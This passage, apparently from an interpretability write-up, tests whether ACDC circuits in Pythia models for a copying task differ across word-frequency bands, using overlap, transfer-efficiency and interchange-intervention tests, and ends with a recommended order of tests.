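| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
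| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

The confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects. But repeating the search with new words from the same band changes the circuit almost as much. Without this same-band ceiling, the index of 0.37 for different bands in Pythia-1.4B could easily look like evidence of two mechanisms.

### Transfer efficiency

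The researchers then tested whether the edges that differed between bands did anything specific to their band. They started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four.

transfer efficiency = average boost on the other conditions / boost on the home condition

Suppose the core alone has an accuracy of 0.40 in every condition. Adding the edges specific to rare words raises accuracy to 0.90 on rare words and to an average of 0.88 in the other conditions. The boosts are 0.50 and 0.48, so the transfer efficiency is 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96. If accuracy in the other conditions rose only to 0.45, the transfer efficiency would be 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10, and the edges would mostly help with rare words.

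| Model | Boost on home condition | Boost on other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. The band-specific edges are therefore useful, but for every band rather than only their own. Around 90% of them appeared in just one of the three searches for their condition, so they were labeled "band-specific" mostly because the search is unstable. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to close at least 99% of the gap between the core and a full circuit.

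A small home advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remained and was statistically significant in every model. The researchers attribute it to their use of activations from corrupted prompts, because the advantage was not significant when they used zeros or averages instead. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Zero ablation reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, which left little to measure. With averages, the home advantage in those models was larger, at about 0.05 to 0.07, but too variable to be significant. It is safer to conclude that any contribution specific to one frequency band is small.

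Whole circuits transferred less evenly than the added edges. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands answered 92% of the higher-frequency prompts correctly, but circuits from the higher-frequency bands answered only 72% of the lower-frequency prompts correctly. The lower-frequency circuits were larger, which may explain the difference.

### Checks on the result

The researchers also used interchange interventions. They replaced the model's whole state at the last token with its state on a prompt from another band, then checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.004.

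This is less convincing than the swaps between addition and months. The researchers report accuracy at the layer where swaps worked best, at or close to the end of every model. By then the state largely determines the answer, so swapping it would transfer the answer even if the model had computed it differently for each band. Swaps in the middle layers would better test whether the computation is the same.

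The positive control is stronger. In the small models that used attention heads for a copying rule and MLP blocks for a memorised one, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Transfer efficiency between the two rules was −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule slightly reduced accuracy on the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they use such different parts of a model. It might not distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their heads.

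The researchers repeated the test on subject–verb agreement and got similar results. They found another 75 circuits, using prompts in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" despite a nearby noun of the opposite grammatical number. For the three frequency bands they could match for word length, transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99. Only Pythia-410M had a significant home advantage, of 0.019. Lower-frequency circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and in four of the five models the higher-frequency circuits transferred better. The uneven transfer on the copying task is therefore not a general effect of word frequency.

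### Keeping only the selected edges

These transfer tests used what the researchers call edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that ACDC selected. Many other studies use source-level evaluation, which keeps all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected edge. If a search selects 2 of a head's 100 outgoing edges, an edge-level test keeps those 2 and a source-level test keeps all 100.

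Evaluating at the source level instead of the edge level raised the accuracy of the core of edges common to all five conditions by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B, where edge-level accuracy was 0.12. A source-level transfer test may therefore succeed because of edges that the search rejected. It can still show that two tasks use the same components, but it provides little evidence about whether they need the same connections.

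### Why word frequency mattered less than wording

Many circuits for indirect objects and entity binding failed to transfer when researchers changed the wording, but changing how common the words were in the copying task made little difference. This is probably because word frequency doesn't affect how the model can identify the answer. The model has to find where the same words occurred earlier and repeat what came next, which induction heads can do for both common and rare words. Removing the ten filler words doesn't change what the model has to do either, and circuits for the short and long versions in Pythia-160M had a transfer efficiency of 97%, even though their Jaccard index was only 0.54.

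Changing the order of the names in an indirect-object prompt affects which clues are useful. Looking for the second name in the pair gives the right answer in only one of the two orders. Rai and colleagues may also have changed which clues were useful when they replaced names with labels such as "Person X". Every label then contains the word "Person", so finding a repeated word is no longer enough to tell which person the prompt mentions twice.

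This explanation fits the results, but the studies used different tasks and methods and did not test it directly. A better test would vary both word frequency and name order in the same task and use one search method throughout.

The Pythia models did settle on their answer later for low-frequency words (78–90% of the way through their layers) than for high-frequency words (61–72%). ACDC also kept or removed each edge for all positions in the prompt at once, so the transfer tests could have missed a difference if the models used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words.

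### An order for the tests

Someone who wants to know whether two patterns carry out the same computation can start with the cheapest tests:

1. Test each circuit on new prompts from its own task, keeping only the selected edges. If either circuit fails, improve it before comparing the two.
2. Compare the overlap between the tasks with the same-task ceiling.
3. Run each circuit on the other task. Judge the result against a second circuit for that task, found on fresh prompts, instead of against a perfect score.
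4. With several tasks or conditions, calculate the transfer efficiency of the edges specific to each one.
5. Swap states between the tasks at a layer where the answer has not yet formed. Write down the predicted answers first, and include some swaps that should give a different answer.
6. Apply the same procedure to two tasks whose mechanisms are known to differ, to check that it can detect a difference.

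The results support different conclusions:

| Result | What a researcher can conclude |
|---|---|
| High overlap, with no further tests | The search selects many of the same units for both tasks, but they may do different work. |
| Low overlap, with no further tests | The search selects different units. Redundant routes or an unstable search could be the reason. |
| Transfer in one direction only | One circuit contains most of what the other task needs, perhaps just because it is larger. |
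| Transfer in neither direction, although both circuits work on their own tasks | The tasks probably depend on at least partly different mechanisms. |
| Transfer in both directions, with a transfer efficiency near 1 | The differences between the circuits matter little for performance on these tasks. |
| Swaps between tasks that give the predicted answers | Both tasks use the swapped information in the same way at that layer, though earlier and later steps may differ. |
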